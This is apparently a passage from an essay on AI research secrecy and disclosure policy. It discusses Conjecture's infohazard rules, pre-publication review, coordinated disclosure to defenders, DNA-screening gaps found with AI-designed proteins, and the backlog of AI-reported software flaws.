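In December 2020 MIRI announced that its main unpublished research had gone more slowly than it had hoped and that it was changing course. In 2024 it made public communication and policy its priorities. The secrecy may have contributed to the disappointing results by cutting researchers off from criticism, as Beren Millidge's objection to such policies would suggest, but the research problem was also extremely hard. Outsiders can't judge whether the unpublished ideas would have helped anyone build AI sooner.

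Leahy went on to co-found Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Its own *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022, covers information that could speed up progress towards AGI, and sorts projects into three levels. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Staff may share a private project with certain groups, such as another safety organisation, and a public one with anybody. New technical projects that might advance AI are secret by default.

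Conjecture's rules cover published techniques as well as new ideas. If a published technique makes training faster, staff mustn't reveal that Conjecture is using it, or is even interested in it, because this could draw attention to it. The rules therefore treat evidence that a technique works, or even a hint of such evidence, as dangerous in itself.

Conjecture limits who knows a secret because each extra person adds a chance of a leak. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that everyone does is 77% for five people and 21% for 30.

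Secrets have no fixed expiry date. A secret project can become private only if everyone working on it and an appointed coordinator, originally Leahy, agree. A private project can become public only if everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. If each of five people independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five do is 59%, and for 30 people it is 4%. The rule therefore makes information harder to release as more people learn it, while the risk of a leak also grows.

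Conjecture recognised that secrecy can hurt productivity, and that most ideas are valuable mainly because they help other people think. It hoped that a common set of rules would let safety organisations talk to each other more freely. The policy is much clearer about who decides than about how to tell whether an idea is dangerous, for which it offers only five examples.

### Review before publication

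Other proposals call for a decision about disclosure before finished work is published. In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues recommended in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers in especially risky areas assess the dangers before choosing how much to disclose. Researchers could publish a general description but not the code, share the work only with trusted organisations, or let people use a system through a central service without releasing the weights. The proposal left open who would assess the dangers.

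In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups, recommended that researchers discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, that laboratories consider those harms early in a project, and that conferences review the riskiest papers separately. Starting early matters because dozens of people may have read a draft by the time a paper reaches a conference. Journals controlled what American physicists published about fission in 1940, but an AI researcher can put a paper online without the approval of a journal or conference.

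*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed that anyone who found evidence of a dangerous capability should report it to a central coordinator. The coordinator would check each report and pass serious ones to defenders able to respond, such as government agencies and companies. For example, if testers found that an unreleased model could break into the software that runs power stations, the software's makers would hear about it before the public did and could start on a fix.

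In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI testing centre, now called CAISI, examine major new models before release. This lets officials learn about a capability, but it doesn't ensure that anyone warns the people who would have to defend against it.

Researchers in biology went further. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer's sequence would produce a dangerous protein. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins on a computer. The screening software missed many of them. The researchers told the software's makers privately and worked with them to improve it before publishing. The improved software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

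The published paper explains the weakness but leaves out the sensitive data and code. To get those, a researcher has to apply to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, which checks who the applicant is and what they want to do. More sensitive material has stricter conditions. Microsoft, where Wittmann and Horvitz work, funded IBBIS to keep the arrangement going indefinitely. The arrangement avoids two problems the Grover team had, because an outside body decides on applications and has the funds to check applicants. It probably also helped that only a few organisations had to improve their software.

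### What leading laboratories publish now

The largest AI companies now disclose much less about their methods than OpenAI did in 2019. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, data and training method out of the technical report, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the bigger reason at the time. OpenAI also listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding o1's raw reasoning.

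In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month waiting period for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Current and former staff said the aim was to protect Google's lead. Open-weight models have been catching up quickly, so a six-month delay may matter commercially.

Companies say more about results than about methods. Examples include OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining-loss records and Jakub Pachocki's statement about the depth of Astra's computation. Outsiders can use such figures to judge a model, but competitors learn little from them about how to build it.

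Developers also publish summaries of their tests for dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic reported an experiment in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those helped by its model Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic published the scores but left out the plans, plainly for safety.

It can be hard to tell whether an AI developer has withheld information out of caution or to protect commercial secrets. A California law that took effect in January 2026 should make this easier. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release new frontier models. They may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow,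 and keep the full version for five years.

A company protecting its lead hides the method but advertises the result to win customers, whereas Conjecture's rules would hide the result as well. Since news of a success can prompt rivals to look for the method, commercial secrecy is probably a poor substitute for a rule designed to slow a dangerous capability. Commercial secrecy also covers harmless tricks that save money, and a company may drop it as soon as publishing becomes good for business.

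### When defenders can't keep up

Telling defenders first helps only if they can act on what they learn. Anthropic has used its models to find security flaws in other people's software, which it reports privately to the people who maintain it. It keeps a public ledger of the results. In November 2026 VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That means only about 4% were marked as fixed.

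Some of the reports may have been too recent for anyone to have dealt with them, and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger doesn't list as fixed. The true share could be a good deal higher. But many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who must confirm each reported flaw, write a fix, and check that it doesn't break anything else.

Suppose a small project receives reports of 60 security flaws at once and can fix 10 a month. The finder promises to publish the details after 90 days, a common deadline in computer security. By then 30 flaws remain. If the finder publishes anyway, attackers get descriptions of 30 flaws that have no patch yet. If the finder waits, fixing the rest takes another three months, and attackers with similar AI models may find the same flaws meanwhile. Sending a tested fix with each report would help more than changing the deadline. If it doubled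 the maintainers' speed, they would fix all 60 flaws within the original 90 days.
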